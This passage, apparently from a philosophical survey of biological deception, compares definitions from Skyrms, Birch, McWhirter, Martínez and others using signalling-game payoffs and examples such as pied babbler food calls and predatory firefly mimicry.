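Birch leaves such cases out on purpose, because behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour evolves, try to explain strategies rather than individual acts. Birch treats biological deception as a technical term and judges a definition by whether it helps research, so a mismatch with ordinary usage matters little. Birch can still accept that a person can deceive someone once, because for people Birch keeps the familiar idea of deception as intentionally causing a false belief.

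Artiga and Paternotte want a single definition of deception for people and other animals, partly because it is often hard to tell whether a monkey that misleads another intends to. They therefore object that the standard biological definitions, which require systematic gains and losses, exclude deception that happens only once. Their example is Bill Clinton's denial of sexual relations with "that woman". Clinton's intention gave the denial the function of misleading, just as a screwdriver's maker gives it the function of driving screws, even if nobody ever uses it.

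The philosopher David Livingstone Smith, who also defines deception by its function, would reject this step. Following Ruth Millikan, Smith holds that a thing can have a function only if it reproduces something earlier, so an intention that occurs only once cannot supply a function. Artiga and Paternotte answer that their notion of function is more liberal. Another reply follows from their later claim that a liar copies what an honest speaker would say, although they don't direct it at Smith. In that sense even an unprecedented lie reproduces a type of utterance, though there may never have been an utterance of that type.

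A single lie can also count as deception if it is treated as part of a standing policy. In game theory, a strategy covers even situations that arise once or never. An antiques dealer might tell the truth about every cheap chair but be ready to lie about any piece worth more than a million pounds when no expert is in the room. If that situation arises only once, the dealer lies once, but the lie is as much a part of the strategy as the honest sales. Animals can also follow a strategy in a single act. A female that mates once in her life sends one mating signal, but the pattern exists across her relatives and ancestors.

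Any act fits some policy if the policy is specific enough. "Lie to this customer about this cabinet on this afternoon" has the form of a policy, but it adds nothing to the fact that the dealer lied. So we need independent evidence for the policy. For example, the dealer may have waited until the expert went to lunch, or turned down an earlier chance to lie about something cheap. Birch's requirement that a strategy be able to pass between generations also excludes policies tailored to a single act, but it may exclude the dealer too. And a person who blurts out a false alibi in panic may have no policy at all. An account based on intention still counts the alibi as deception, because the speaker said it to mislead.

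Whether a single lie misinforms the receiver also depends on which other signals it is judged with. Fallis and Lewis note that a completely new signal wouldn't change any probabilities, because signals have no meaning outside a strategy for using them. Suppose Nora has called in sick only once in her career, to go to a football match. Judged by her own record, a sick call from Nora always means she is well, so it doesn't misinform her manager. It misinforms the manager only because other people's sick calls are usually true.

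### Using a signal differently from everyone else

McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, offers a definition of deception that takes account of the population in which the signalling happens. It replaces misinformation with misuse, on the assumption that the receiver knows only how the average sender behaves. A sender misuses a signal in a given state if two conditions hold:

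P(actual state | signal from this sender) > P(actual state | signal from the average sender)

P(some other state | signal from the average sender) > P(that state | signal from this sender)

Someone who knew this sender's habits would assign a higher probability to the actual state than the receiver does, and a lower probability to some false state. McWhirter keeps Skyrms's conditions that the sender gains and the receiver loses.

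Suppose that 90% of the sick calls in Nora's firm are true. Nora is always well when she calls in sick, while the average worker is well only 10% of the time, so she meets both conditions. Omar has called in sick 20 times. He was ill the first 19 times, but the twentieth time he went to the match with Nora. When Omar calls in sick, the probability that he is well is 5%, which is lower than the average worker's 10%. The first condition fails, so Omar hasn't misused the signal, although he has misled the manager just as much as Nora has. An isolated lie therefore escapes this definition more easily when the person has a better record.

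A defender could treat "Omar on match days" as a separate type of sender, whose calls are always false. But this repeats the dealer's made-to-measure policy, because any lie counts as misuse if we divide senders finely enough.

The account also implies that nobody can misuse a signal if every sender follows the same strategy. McWhirter accepts this, arguing that receivers in such a population have learned how senders use the signal. Fallis and Lewis object that if every female follows the strategy of System 1.2, amphibious females who send T still mislead males and still benefit. The sentinel birds that make false calls to clear the feeding ground are a clearer case. By this account, if every sentinel does this at the same 5% rate, none of them misuses the call. Even if the receivers have learned exactly how often the calls are false, they still do best to flee, and they lose food each time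 a sentinel tricks them.

Whether a signal is misused can also depend on the population's makeup, even when that makeup makes no difference to any receiver. The rates in System 1.2 could come from females who each mix their signals, or from a divided population in which 7/9 of the terrestrial females always signal their true type and the rest always signal the wrong one. The male's probabilities and everyone's payoffs are the same in both cases. In the mixed population there is no misuse. In the divided one, an amphibious female who always signals the wrong type misuses T, but so does a terrestrial female who always signals the right one, which means she deceives the male with a true signal. When she sends T, the probability that she is terrestrial is 1, compared with 7/9 for the average sender. Because the male doesn't know her type for certain, she gets 10 instead of 2 and he gets 8 instead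 of 10.

Fallis and Lewis give a similar example. In their population, signal 1 moves the receiver's probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). One unusual sender uses the signal only in states 1 and 2. When it sends the signal in state 1, both conditions for misuse hold, because for this sender the probability of state 1 after the signal is 1/2 and that of state 3 is 0. Yet the receiver's probabilities have become more accurate. Birch points out more generally that a sender may depart from common usage just because it has found a way to convey more information. The payoff conditions are meant to exclude harmless cases, but Fallis and Lewis observe that these same conditions fail to exclude accidents in Game 2.

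In the doctoral dissertation *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, McWhirter claims that the definition allows universal deception at equilibrium, contrary to Kant. The two conditions for misuse could permit this in a population with equal numbers of terrestrial and amphibious females, where half of each type belong to a family that always signals its true type and half to a family that always signals the wrong one. Males can't tell the families apart, so each signal leaves the probability of either type at one half, and they always choose the beach. Every female gets a payoff of 10 and has no reason to change her signal. Every female also misuses her signal, because anyone who knew her family could work out her type from it. By Skyrms's comparison, she gains and the male loses. All the females are therefore deceiving the males, even though their signals don't change the males'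 probabilities.

McWhirter's idea about what the receiver knows doesn't depend on the definition of misuse. A manager who can't tell workers' habits apart has to rely on the average, which is why an isolated lie can misinform. Omar's call leads the manager to think he is 90% likely to be ill, when he is well. The misinformation is not an accident, because Omar called in order to be believed, and that would be true even if all his colleagues did the same.

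## Must the sender gain and the receiver lose?

When an amphibious female in Skyrms's mating game sends the signal she shares with terrestrial females, the male takes her to the beach and gets a payoff of 8. He would have got 10 if he had known her type, so by Skyrms's comparison he has lost 2. The table adds a comparison with the case of no signals, where the male always chooses the water. It lists the female's payoff first.

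| | No signals | Signals as the females use them | Male knows her type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 0, 0 | 10, 8 | 2, 10 |
| Amphibious | 2, 10 | 10, 8 | 2, 10 |
| Aquatic | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Average | 4, 6.7 | 10, 8.7 | 4.7, 10 |

Compared with having no signals, the male still loses 2 when the female is amphibious, because without signals he would have chosen the water and been right by luck. But when she is terrestrial, he gains 8. The shared signal shifts his probabilities in the same way both times, yet on this comparison only the amphibious female deceives him. On average, he does 2 better with the signals than without them, and 1.3 worse than he would with full knowledge.

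Some comparisons settle in advance whether the receiver loses. A receiver that makes its best response can never average less than it would without signals, because it could ignore them. If "expense" meant averaging less than without signals, no such receiver could be deceived, even by a bird that gives false alarms to steal food. If the receiver is instead compared with one that knows the state, it can never benefit from a white lie, as long as payoffs depend only on the state and the act. A receiver that knows the state can pick the best act for it, so a misinformed receiver can at most do equally well.

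### Weak and strong deception

The argument for requiring the receiver to lose is that this narrows the very broad category of signals that definitions such as Skyrms's and Maynard Smith and Harper's start from. Birch explains that it does so without anyone having to say what a signal means or whether it is false.

Skyrms was not committed to the requirement. He distinguished weak deception, which only has to benefit the sender, from strong deception, which also harms the receiver. By his comparison, they differ only when two acts are equally good for the receiver. Suppose there are equally rich berry patches to the north and south, and a bird that nests in the north gives a signal that makes the northern patch seem bare. The other bird flies south and eats just as well, while the sender has the northern berries to itself. This deception is only weak, because the receiver isn't harmed.

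With other comparisons, weak deception covers much more. Birch expects it to include every ambiguous signal that regularly benefits its sender. Compared with having no signals, the terrestrial female's signal raises her payoff from 0 to 10 and the male's from 0 to 8. It would be strange to call this deception, and requiring the receiver to lose avoids that result.

One argument against requiring the receiver to lose is that the loss doesn't explain why the sender uses the signal. The sentinel bird that calls under a clear sky gains 3 from the food its companion leaves behind, while the companion loses 1. If food were so plentiful that the companion lost nothing, the sentinel could still gain 3 from a tastier meal, and selection would make false calls more common at the same rate. The loss does affect how long the trick can last, because it eventually makes receivers do better by ignoring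 the calls. Without a loss, they would have no reason to stop fleeing.

Observers also often can't tell whether the receiver has lost anything. Artiga and Paternotte discuss Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who had hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie. Afterwards, Yeroen limped only when Nikkie was around. They say the limp was clearly deception if it kept Nikkie from attacking, although nobody knows whether Nikkie would have gained by attacking. A bird that overlooks a stick insect may also lose nothing if it can easily find other prey.

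Artiga and Paternotte reject both payoff conditions because a lie can help both people, help only the speaker, help the hearer but hurt the speaker, or hurt both. For example, someone who spreads a damaging rumour may also get a reputation as a gossip. They couldn't find real animal signals that help the receiver or harm the sender, so they invented examples. In one, a mutant monkey can detect a predator that the others miss, and it warns them with the existing alarm for a different predator. The group's escape is badly suited to the real danger but better than staying put, and the caller makes itself easier to spot.

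Birch judges a definition by how well it guides research, not by whether it fits human lies. If the definition of deception requires harm to the receiver, biologists who find a similar trick that helps the receiver will describe it in other terms and may never notice the similarity. Birch thinks this has already happened with a Kalahari bird.

### A food call without food

Pied babblers live in family groups in southern Africa. All the adults in a group help feed the young, and they purr when they bring food. Raihani and Ridley (2007), in *Adult vocalizations during provisioning*, found that nestlings begged when they heard recordings of these calls, and that fledglings, which had left the nest, approached calling adults.

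The young learn what the purr means. Milius, in *Purring birds teach their chicks to beg*, describes an experiment in which Nichola Raihani and Amanda Ridley played extra purrs near nests where adults were just starting to use the call. Chicks that heard the recordings at mealtimes begged readily at a purr after two days, sooner than others their age. Chicks that heard them when there was no food responded little or not at all.

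Older fledglings that can feed themselves still benefit from the call. Radford and Ridley (2006), in *Recruitment Calling*, observed 12 groups and found that adults foraging alone purred only at food that was both plentiful and easy to share. After 82 of 108 such calls, another bird arrived within 20 seconds. Fledglings that responded found food faster than in their previous patches. These calls are honest, because there is food where the adult is calling.

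Adults also purr when they have no food to give. Raihani and Ridley played recordings of these purrs too, and the young responded just as they did to purrs that came with food, which suggests that they expected to be fed. Adults seemed to use this expectation to get fledglings to move, for instance to lead them away from predators. The fledglings got no food but still benefited. Birch adds that adults use the call this way in the minutes after an alarm, especially on the day the young leave the nest, and that the fledglings respond by moving away from where the predator was seen.

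This looks like a white lie. The fledgling can gain from misinformation because a receiver that knows the state doesn't always know what to do about it. Full knowledge is always at least as good only for a receiver that acts well on it. Suppose a fledgling that sees a predator freezes and gets a payoff of 3, while one that follows a purr gets 8, the highest payoff available. The purr then gives the fledgling 5 more than it would have got by seeing the predator, but no more than a fully informed bird that always acts well would get, and Skyrms's comparison assumes a bird of that kind.

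Birch thinks that few species meet the conditions for deception of this kind. The sender must know more than the receiver about both the state and how the receiver should respond to it, and must have an interest in helping. That combination is most likely between adults and young that are still learning. The babblers are the only convincing animal example Birch has found.

### Gains through relatives

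Whether the babbler's call benefits the sender depends on how biologists count benefits. An animal's *classical fitness* is its own survival and reproduction. Its *inclusive fitness* also includes its effects on relatives, each multiplied by how closely related they are. Suppose a purr near a predator costs an adult 0.05 expected offspring, because the predator may notice it, and increases a fledgling's expected offspring by 0.4. If the two are full siblings, their relatedness is 1/2, and the effect on the adult's inclusive fitness is

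−0.05 + 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.15

The adult loses by the classical measure and gains by the inclusive one, so selection can favour the call.

Biologists call an act *altruistic* if it lowers the actor's classical fitness and raises someone else's. If deception requires the sender to gain classical fitness, altruistic deception is impossible by definition. Fallis and Lewis follow Skyrms in counting benefits to relatives, so they can accept that the adult benefits. Birch warns that inclusive fitness is hard to calculate in signalling games without counting some benefits twice.

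Nobody has shown that the babblers' call is altruistic. Parents that save their own young increase their own reproductive success, so the call could be altruistic only when other adults in the group make it. Calling near a predator probably carries some risk, but Birch finds too little evidence to say whether it lowers the caller's lifetime reproduction. The call is at least cooperative, since the fledgling benefits and selection has probably maintained the call for that reason. Milius reports that adults lose weight when they purr a lot, but that loss comes from teaching the young, not from leading them away from danger.

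### Birch's definition

To make room for such cases, Birch defines deception by why the receiver responds, not by who gains. Suppose a sender uses signal S in state X, and the receiver responds with behaviour B. For the babblers, S is the purr, X is a nearby predator and no food, and B is approaching the adult. The signal is deceptive if it meets four conditions:

1. Sending S in X makes the receiver do B.
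2. The receiver does B not because B benefits receivers in X, but because B benefits them in some other state, X′, which S makes more probable.
3. The sender uses S in X as part of a strategy.
4. Selection has maintained that strategy at least partly because of the payoffs that result when receivers do B in X.

Fledglings approach a purring adult because they have learned that doing so brings food, not because they have learned anything about predators. Adults use the call regularly, and selection has presumably maintained this use because it saves fledglings. So the purr is deceptive even though it helps the fledgling. The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, fits the same pattern but benefits at the receiver's expense. It gives false alarms that scare meerkats away from their food, and then steals it. Meerkats flee because fleeing is worthwhile when a predator really is near.

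None of the conditions requires anyone to lose. The second allows the receiver to benefit in X, as long as that benefit is not why it responds. The fourth requires someone to benefit, but this can be the receiver. The fourth condition also excludes honest mistakes. If a sentinel mistakes a pigeon for a hawk and calls, its companion flees, but the effects of fleeing from pigeons have not helped to maintain the sentinel's habit of calling.

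The second condition may be harder for the babblers to meet than Birch suggests. Adults purr at the nest although it uses energy and doesn't seem to make feeding any quicker, probably because they can later use the call to lead the young to food and away from danger. If so, fledglings come to a purr partly because earlier fledglings that came were more likely to survive predators. Selection may also have favoured chicks that learn the call quickly, for the same reason. An individual fledgling still learns to respond only from being fed, and Birch relies on this history. But over many generations, escape from predators may also be part of the explanation, and the definition doesn't specify which history counts.

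The invented monkey raises the same difficulty. When it first uses the old alarm for a new predator, the others flee only because fleeing has saved them from the old one. Under Birch's conditions, the call can be deceptive once selection has begun to maintain this new use. But if monkeys that flee also survive the new predator more often, selection will come to maintain their response because it saves them from both predators, and the call will then be an ordinary alarm for both.

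### When there are too few signals

Some senders are ambiguous because they have too few signals. A species with two alarm calls and three kinds of predator has to use at least one call for two kinds of predator. Each time an animal gives that call, the call raises the probability of a predator that isn't there. By Skyrms's test the animal misinforms the others, although it is helping them as much as its calls allow.

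Birch argues that Artiga and Paternotte's functional definition would count such calls as deceptive. The call has the function of putting the receiver in a certain internal state, and by Skyrms's test that state is misinformative whichever predator is near. But Artiga and Paternotte don't commit to Skyrms's test. By an accuracy test, a call that correctly rules out one of three equally likely predators doesn't misinform anyone.

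Requiring the receiver to lose doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier game with matching interests and two signals for three states, the receiver responds to the shared signal with the act for state 1, so in state 2 it gets 0 instead of 10. This is a bigger loss than the male suffers in the mating game. But the sender also gets 0 instead of 10, which shows that it isn't exploiting the receiver. So we need the sender's payoff, not the receiver's, to tell ambiguity from deception here.

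Birch says that the second condition excludes these cases, because the receiver's response is advantageous in both states the signal indicates. This is true of a call for two kinds of hawk if hiding works against both, but not of the game just described, where the receiver's act is useless in state 2 and persists only because it works in state 1. The fourth condition excludes that game's signal instead, because the act gives nobody a payoff in state 2, so payoffs in that state can't have helped to maintain the sender's strategy.

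We can test whether a sender is ambiguous only for lack of signals by giving it another one. In the game with matching interests, a third signal would let the sender distinguish all three states and raise both players' average payoffs from 6.7 to 10. An extra signal wouldn't help the females in the mating game. Fallis and Lewis assume that they can already send as many different signals as they like, and a terrestrial or amphibious female who revealed her type would get 2 instead of 10. Their ambiguity serves their own interests, but by Birch's definition it isn't deceptive either, since the male chooses the beach because it gives him 8 with both types.

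### A fair code with misleading signals

Martínez objects to judging signals one at a time. In information theory, an encoder turns messages into signals and a decoder turns them back into messages. Martínez treats a sender and receiver as an encoder and decoder that run a channel together. The sender turns states into signals, and the receiver turns signals into acts. Both care about the resulting *code*, meaning the probability of each act in each state, rather than any single signal.

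The players may disagree about which errors are worst. Martínez therefore gives each player a measure of *distortion*, which is how far its payoff falls short of the best possible:

distortion = (highest payoff − actual payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff)

In the mating game, payoffs range from 0 to 10, so a payoff of 8 is a distortion of 0.2. The *rate* of a code is the amount of information, in bits, that the acts carry about the states. Every channel has a maximum rate and can't carry a code with a higher rate. With three equally likely states and matching interests, guessing requires no bits and is wrong two thirds of the time, while perfect coordination requires 1.58 bits.

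With mixed interests, the players can't both have zero distortion. Each code below is efficient, meaning no other code would improve one player's average without lowering the other's. The percentages show how often the pair ends up at each place.

| Code | Terrestrial | Amphibious | Aquatic | Female's average | Male's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for Sender | Beach | Beach | Water | 10 | 8.7 |
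| Center | Beach 70%, dry land 30% | Water 70%, beach 30% | Water | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| Best for Receiver | Dry land | Water | Water | 4.7 | 10 |

Best for Sender is the equilibrium that Skyrms used as an example of deception. In Best for Receiver, which is also an equilibrium, terrestrial females send one signal, the others send another, and the male responds by going to dry land or water. He never goes to the beach, so a female has nothing to gain by hiding her type. Both codes have a rate of 0.92 bits, so the female in Best for Sender isn't providing less information overall. Martínez argues that the female manipulates the male in Best for Sender by withholding information if and only if the male manipulates her in Best for Receiver by withholding an act.

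Center is exactly halfway between the other two codes for both players, and Martínez suggests it as one of several fair compromises. One way to produce it is to have three signals and let the male respond to signal 1 with dry land, to signal 2 with water and to signal 3 with the beach. Terrestrial females then send signal 3 70% of the time, and amphibious females send it 30% of the time. After signal 3, the male's probabilities are

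(0.7, 0.3, 0)

When an amphibious female sends signal 3, the probability of her true type falls from 0.33 to 0.3. The signal therefore misinforms the male by Skyrms's test and by the accuracy scores. His Brier score, for example, worsens from 0.67 to 0.98. She gets a payoff of 10 instead of 2, and he gets 8 instead of 10. By Skyrms's definition she has deceived him, although both follow a code that Martínez designed to be fair. Martínez thinks it is wrong to call such signals exploitative, but doesn't reject the definition.

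Martínez says that signal 2 is also deceptive, but it doesn't meet Skyrms's payoff conditions. The male chooses the water, as he would have if he had known that the female was amphibious or aquatic, so neither gains or loses.

The example also depends on the uneven 70%/30% split. If terrestrial and amphibious females each sent signal 3 half the time, both players' averages would be the same as in Center. The male's probabilities after signal 3 would be (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is more accurate than his probabilities without a signal. This even version is still deceptive by Skyrms's test, but not by a test that requires the signal to lower accuracy. The even version has a slightly higher rate than the uneven one, 0.79 bits compared with 0.74, so the uneven, misleading version is needed only if the channel can't carry the higher rate.

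Center isn't stable either. An amphibious female gets 10 from signal 3 but only 2 from signal 2, for an average of 4.4. Under the replicator dynamics, the share of signal 3 among amphibious females would rise from 30% to 68% in one season and to 91% in two. Martínez acknowledges that no equilibrium produces any of the fairer compromises. Center is fair because amphibious females usually send signal 2 when signal 3 would benefit them more. The fairness of the whole code therefore doesn't show that signal 3 is harmless each time they send it.

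*Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* defends judging individual signals. It argues that, even within a shared code, signals that reflect the facts a receiver needs differ from signals designed to control what the receiver does. Its example is a health agency that advises the public against wearing masks during a pandemic to save them for doctors. If all that matters is how well the acts suit the states, this advice is unobjectionable.

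A reader commenting on the essay adds that other uses of the same code provide a standard for comparison. If most senders use a signal in a way that helps receivers who take it at face value, a sender that uses it only to control receivers' actions stands out by comparison. The deceiver depends on the honest senders, because receivers can't easily tell it apart from them. Receivers could reduce the risk of being misled by trusting signals less, but they would then lose some of the value of the honest ones.

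This reply works well for false alarms. The companion of the sentinel that calls to get food totals 340 over 1,000 occasions, compared with 380 if there were no false calls. It still does well out of the arrangement, and one could even regard losing 40 as a fair exchange for having a lookout. But each false call is deceptive even if the code as a whole is fair, since the companion flees from an empty sky only because other calls come with real hawks, and the sentinel makes the false calls to get its food.

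It works less well for Center, where every amphibious female uses signal 3 in the same way, so she can't be compared with more honest users. The male's response doesn't depend on mistaking amphibious females for terrestrial ones, since he gets 8 at the beach with either. Signal 3 therefore isn't deceptive by Birch's definition. Martínez's example counts against Skyrms's definition, but it doesn't show that individual signals can't be judged.

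## Is it still deception once the receiver expects it?

Male fireflies of the genus *Photinus* flash a pattern particular to their species as they fly at night, and a perched female of the same species flashes back. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, give the same answer and eat the males that come. The entomologist James Lloyd followed 199 males of one *Photinus* species for a total of 10.9 miles, during which they gave 7,988 flash patterns. El-Hani, Queiroz and Stjernfelt report in *Firefly Femmes Fatales* (2009) that only two females of the males' own species answered, compared with 11 *Photuris* females.

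In this small sample, an answering mating flash came from a mate about 15% of the time and from a predator about 85%. Assuming every female in range answered, any one flash pattern had a 2 in 7,988 chance of reaching a mate and an 11 in 7,988 chance of reaching a predator. An answer multiplies both chances by about 614.

Males still have good reason to approach, since a male that ignored every answering flash would be safe from this trick but would leave no offspring. *Photuris* females catch only about 10–15% of the males they try to lure. If males approached all 13 answering flashes, the 11 predators would catch one or two of them, and the other two flashes would lead to mates.

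A male *Photinus macdermotti* usually lands a few centimetres or more from an answering light and walks the rest of the way, flashing at longer and irregular intervals. El-Hani and colleagues interpret this caution as an evolved response to predatory *Photuris* females. When a female answers one male, rival males often insert an extra flash into his pattern, as hunting *Photuris* females sometimes do. Lloyd thought the rivals were imitating the predator to scare off competitors, which would work only on males that had already adapted to predators.

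If males have adapted to the false flashes, it is unclear whether those flashes still deceive them.

### How a false signal can inform

Zack M. Davis's essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* works through the puzzle with invented numbers. A male explores a patch of forest that has a 1/3 probability of holding a mate, 1/6 of holding a predator, and 1/2 of holding nothing of interest. At first only mates give the mating flash, so males evolve to treat it as proof of a mate. Then predators start to copy the flash.

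| | Mate | Predator | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a flash | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| After a flash, when mimicry is new | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After a flash, once males have adapted | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

When mimicry is new, a male that sees a predator's flash responds as if the chance of a predator had fallen from 1/6 to zero. This is misinformation. Once every predator copies the flash and males have adapted, they respond as if the chance had doubled to 1/3, which is correct. When the flash comes from a predator, two measures of how far the probabilities are from the truth improve on their values before the flash. The logarithmic score goes from 2.58 to 1.58, and the Brier score from 1.06 to 0.89.

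A signal can misinform a receiver even if the receiver expects it to be false some of the time. The sentinel bird's companion can be perfectly adapted to false alarms at a rate of 5%, and each one still raises the probability of a hawk from 20% to 83% when the sky is clear. The adapted fireflies avoid being misinformed because their game has a third state, an empty patch. The flash correctly rules out that state and leaves mates twice as likely as predators, just as they were before.

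Expectation can remove more of the misinformation when the receiver can undo the falsehood. The essay quotes a business executive who asks, "if everyone knows that we're lying, is a lie really a lie?" Suppose all the managers in a firm inflate their sales forecasts by 20%. A boss who expects this can divide each forecast by 1.2 to recover the true figure. An honest manager who forecasts 100 will then mislead the boss, who will expect about 83. A male firefly can't make this kind of correction, because mates and predators send him the same flash.

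Whether the fireflies count as deceptive also depends on how finely we divide the states. A reader commenting on the essay imagines a population of good people who tell the truth (49%), evil people who also tell the truth (49%) and evil people who lie (2%). Someone who says "I'm good" is either good or an evil liar, so the statement raises the probability that the speaker is an evil liar from 2% to about 4%. But it lowers the probability that the speaker is evil from 51% to about 4%. If a listener cares only whether the speaker is good or evil, the liar has thoroughly misinformed them.

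The same happens if we merge "predator" and "nothing" into "no mate". A predator's flash then lowers the probability of the actual state from 2/3 to 1/3. Three states are the better choice here, since a predator is much worse for a male than an empty patch, but it is uncomfortable for a theory of deception to depend on this choice.

### Accepting that the deception ends

Fallis and Lewis originally accepted that an established *Photuris* flash isn't deceptive. They agreed with Skyrms that it seems deceptive, but held that deception requires misleading the receiver, which the flash no longer does. It indicates to the male that a female of one genus or the other is nearby, which is true. In their view, the predator is being sneaky by not revealing her genus.

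This answer fits their view of the shell game, since the flash rules out a false possibility just as an empty cup does. Skyrms's test avoids their conclusion because the flash raises the probability of a mate from 1/3 to 2/3 when there is none. But under the same test, the empty cup is also misleading.

The cost is considerable. Birch objects that biologists treat cases of this type as core examples of deception. Davis's figures also lead to an odd result if we let the mimicry spread gradually. Suppose a fraction f of predators copy the flash. Then

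P(predator | flash) = (f/6) / (1/3 + f/6) = f / (2 + f)

This is below the initial 1/6 only while f is less than 0.4. By the logarithmic score, a predator's flash therefore misinforms adapted males until 40% of predators use it, and informs them from then on. By the Brier score, the change comes at about 75%. The flash stops being deceptive because enough other predators use it too, although each predator does the same thing for the same reason throughout.

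Another commenter on the essay argues that the probability of the actual state is the wrong thing to look at. Suppose a seeker is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two thirds of witnesses want to help, and the rest want to send the seeker as far from it as possible. When the object is in the north, a hostile witness says "south". The probability of north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because the seeker knows some witnesses are hostile. But the probability of south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, so the seeker walks directly away from the object.

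Here the two scores disagree. The logarithmic score improves from 2 to 1.58, but the Brier score worsens from 0.75 to 0.89 because so much of the probability is now on one wrong direction. By the Brier score, the witness therefore misinforms the seeker, though by Davis's figures the firefly doesn't misinform the male. The comment's point applies to both. The predator profits from the rise in the probability of a mate, and the rise in the probability of a predator is a side effect it would be better off without.

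Fallis and Lewis later changed their minds. Their new account of content, mentioned earlier, treats mimicry as deceptive, although they still grant that the receiver learns something true, namely that it is facing either the real thing or a mimic.

### Uses that would undermine the signal

Godfrey-Smith locates the deception in the difference between how mates and predators use the same flash. Males respond to the flash because it sometimes leads them to mates, so the mates' use helps maintain the response. If the predators' use became common enough, it would undermine that response. On this view, the males' adaptation doesn't end the deception, because only the honest flashes keep them responding.

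This explains why it is natural to call the flash a mating signal rather than a signal for "mate or predator", even though the longer name better describes its statistics. It also fits what biologists know about mimicry. Artiga and Paternotte note that aggressive mimicry, in which a predator imitates something harmless or attractive, usually benefits the predator less as it becomes more common.

Fallis and Lewis formalize Godfrey-Smith's test. A sender's use of a signal in a particular state is undermining if, as the sender uses the signal more often in that state, the receiver would at some point do better with a response different from its present one.

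The formal test can give the wrong answer for Davis's fireflies. Suppose a male gets 1 from finding a mate, −1 from meeting a predator and 0 from staying away. If all predators already copy the flash, approaching gives him an average of 2/3 − 1/3, or 1/3, so he should approach. Predators can't copy the flash any more often, so their use of it isn't undermining. But if he gets −3 from meeting a predator, approaching is worthwhile only while fewer than two thirds of predators copy the flash, so the same use is undermining. The test therefore counts the flash as deceptive only when being caught is bad enough, which seems strange.

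The formal test gives this result because it varies the predators' behaviour but not their number. Godfrey-Smith's wording, "if more common", can cover both. With a payoff loss of 1, males would do better to stay away if predators outnumbered mates, so more predators would undermine the signal. This reading preserves the verdict on fireflies, but it requires the test to include different environments as well as different strategies.

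Fallis and Lewis reject the test even as a formal rule for strategies, and they give counterexamples in both directions. In Game 3, selection spreads the misleading use of signal 1 in state 2. The receiver's best response stays the same even when senders always use signal 1 in that state, so a use can be deceptive without being undermining.

Conversely, the amphibious female's signal A in Signaling System 1.2 is accurate, but if it became common enough, the male would switch from the beach to the water. Fallis and Lewis conclude that an accurate signal can be undermining. A defender of Godfrey-Smith might add the stronger requirement that the receiver go back to doing what it would do with no signals at all, but signal A meets that requirement too, because the male would also choose the water without signals.

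### Frequent lies that do not end communication

Martínez (2015), in *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games*, challenges the link between deception and undermining more directly. He presents games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent and information still passes from sender to receiver. If such games exist, a deceptive signal can become more common without destroying the system it exploits.

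Whether Martínez's games show this depends on what undermining means. According to Fallis and Lewis, Martínez counts a use as undermining if making it universal would stop the receiver from responding differently to different signals. Fallis and Lewis think this is the wrong standard. In one of the games, the receiver ends up always doing the same act only because it receives just one signal. It would still respond differently if another signal arrived.

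Martínez also offers a game as an example of deception without undermining. If senders always used signal 3 in state 1, the receiver would switch to act 2 in response to signal 3, but it would still respond differently to different signals. Martínez therefore counts this use of signal 3 as harmless to the system, but it is undermining by Fallis and Lewis's test. Fallis and Lewis reject the game as a counterexample to Godfrey-Smith, though they agree that deception can occur without undermining.

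A simpler constructed case avoids most of the dispute. The two birds from earlier are feeding, and a hawk is near on 20% of occasions. The receiver gets 9 for hiding from a real hawk, 1 for feeding under a clear sky, and 0 otherwise. It should therefore hide whenever the chance of a hawk is above 10%, and without signals it would always hide. The sender calls at every hawk, but also calls under a clear sky to get the food for itself.

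| Share of clear skies with a false call | Probability of a hawk after a call | Receiver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 2.56 |
| 50% | 33% | 2.20 |
| 90% | 22% | 1.88 |
| 99% | 20.2% | 1.81 |

The receiver does best to hide at every call, however common false calls become. As long as the sender sometimes stays silent, silence guarantees that no hawk is near, and the receiver does better than the 1.80 it would get without signals. Every false call still misinforms the receiver, because it raises the probability of a hawk above 20% when no hawk is near. There are only two states, so all the tests of misinformation give the same result.

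These false alarms are as clear a case of deception as any in the literature, but they aren't undermining by the formal test. Godfrey-Smith could reply that they undermine the call's information, if not the receiver's response, because the call would carry no information if false alarms reached a rate of 100%. That reply is reasonable, but it changes the test from loss of response to loss of information. It also wouldn't work for Game 3, where signal 1 still carries information after its misleading use has spread as far as it can.

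### Why the male responds

Birch's definition depends on the history of the receiver's response. A male approaches a flash because doing so has led earlier males to mates. The predator exploits a response that exists for another reason. This remains true after males have adapted, whether or not more mimicry would make the system collapse.

Birch compares this with Godfrey-Smith's distinction but stresses that the two can disagree, since one concerns the signal's history and the other its current effects. History gives the better answer in the constructed case of the two birds. The receiver hides when it hears a call because hiding has saved birds from hawks, and this remains the explanation however many calls are false.

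The careful *Photinus macdermotti* male is harder to classify. He approaches the light because it may come from a mate, but he lands short of it and walks because it may come from a predator. If the behaviour in Birch's definition is "approach", he is exploited in the usual way. If it is "land nearby and walk", part of the explanation is that this behaviour protects males from predators, and the definition requires that no such benefit explain the response. The natural solution is to apply the definition only to his approach, since that is the part of his behaviour that serves the predator. But we then have to choose how to divide up the behaviour, much as we have to choose how to divide up the states to measure misinformation.

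Birch's definition also has a problem with probability, because it requires the signal to raise the chance of the state that explains the response. Suppose *Photinus* females evolved a new flash and only predators still used the old one. Males might keep responding to the old flash for some generations. If we calculate the probabilities from what senders now do, the old flash makes a predator certain and a mate impossible. It therefore doesn't misinform the males by any probability-based test, or deceive them by Birch's definition. Yet every male that comes to it has been fooled. Birch could fix this by requiring only that the signal raised the chance of a mate while the response was evolving.

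*Problems for Predictive Information* (2020) argues that systems away from evolutionary stability are important for a wider debate about animal communication. Some theories explain signals by what they allow receivers to predict, and others by how they influence receivers. Both kinds usually recognise the same acts as communication, but they describe deceptive signals differently in some unstable systems found in nature. The abandoned mating flash shows how this could happen, because it predicts a predator perfectly but influences males as though it predicted a mate.

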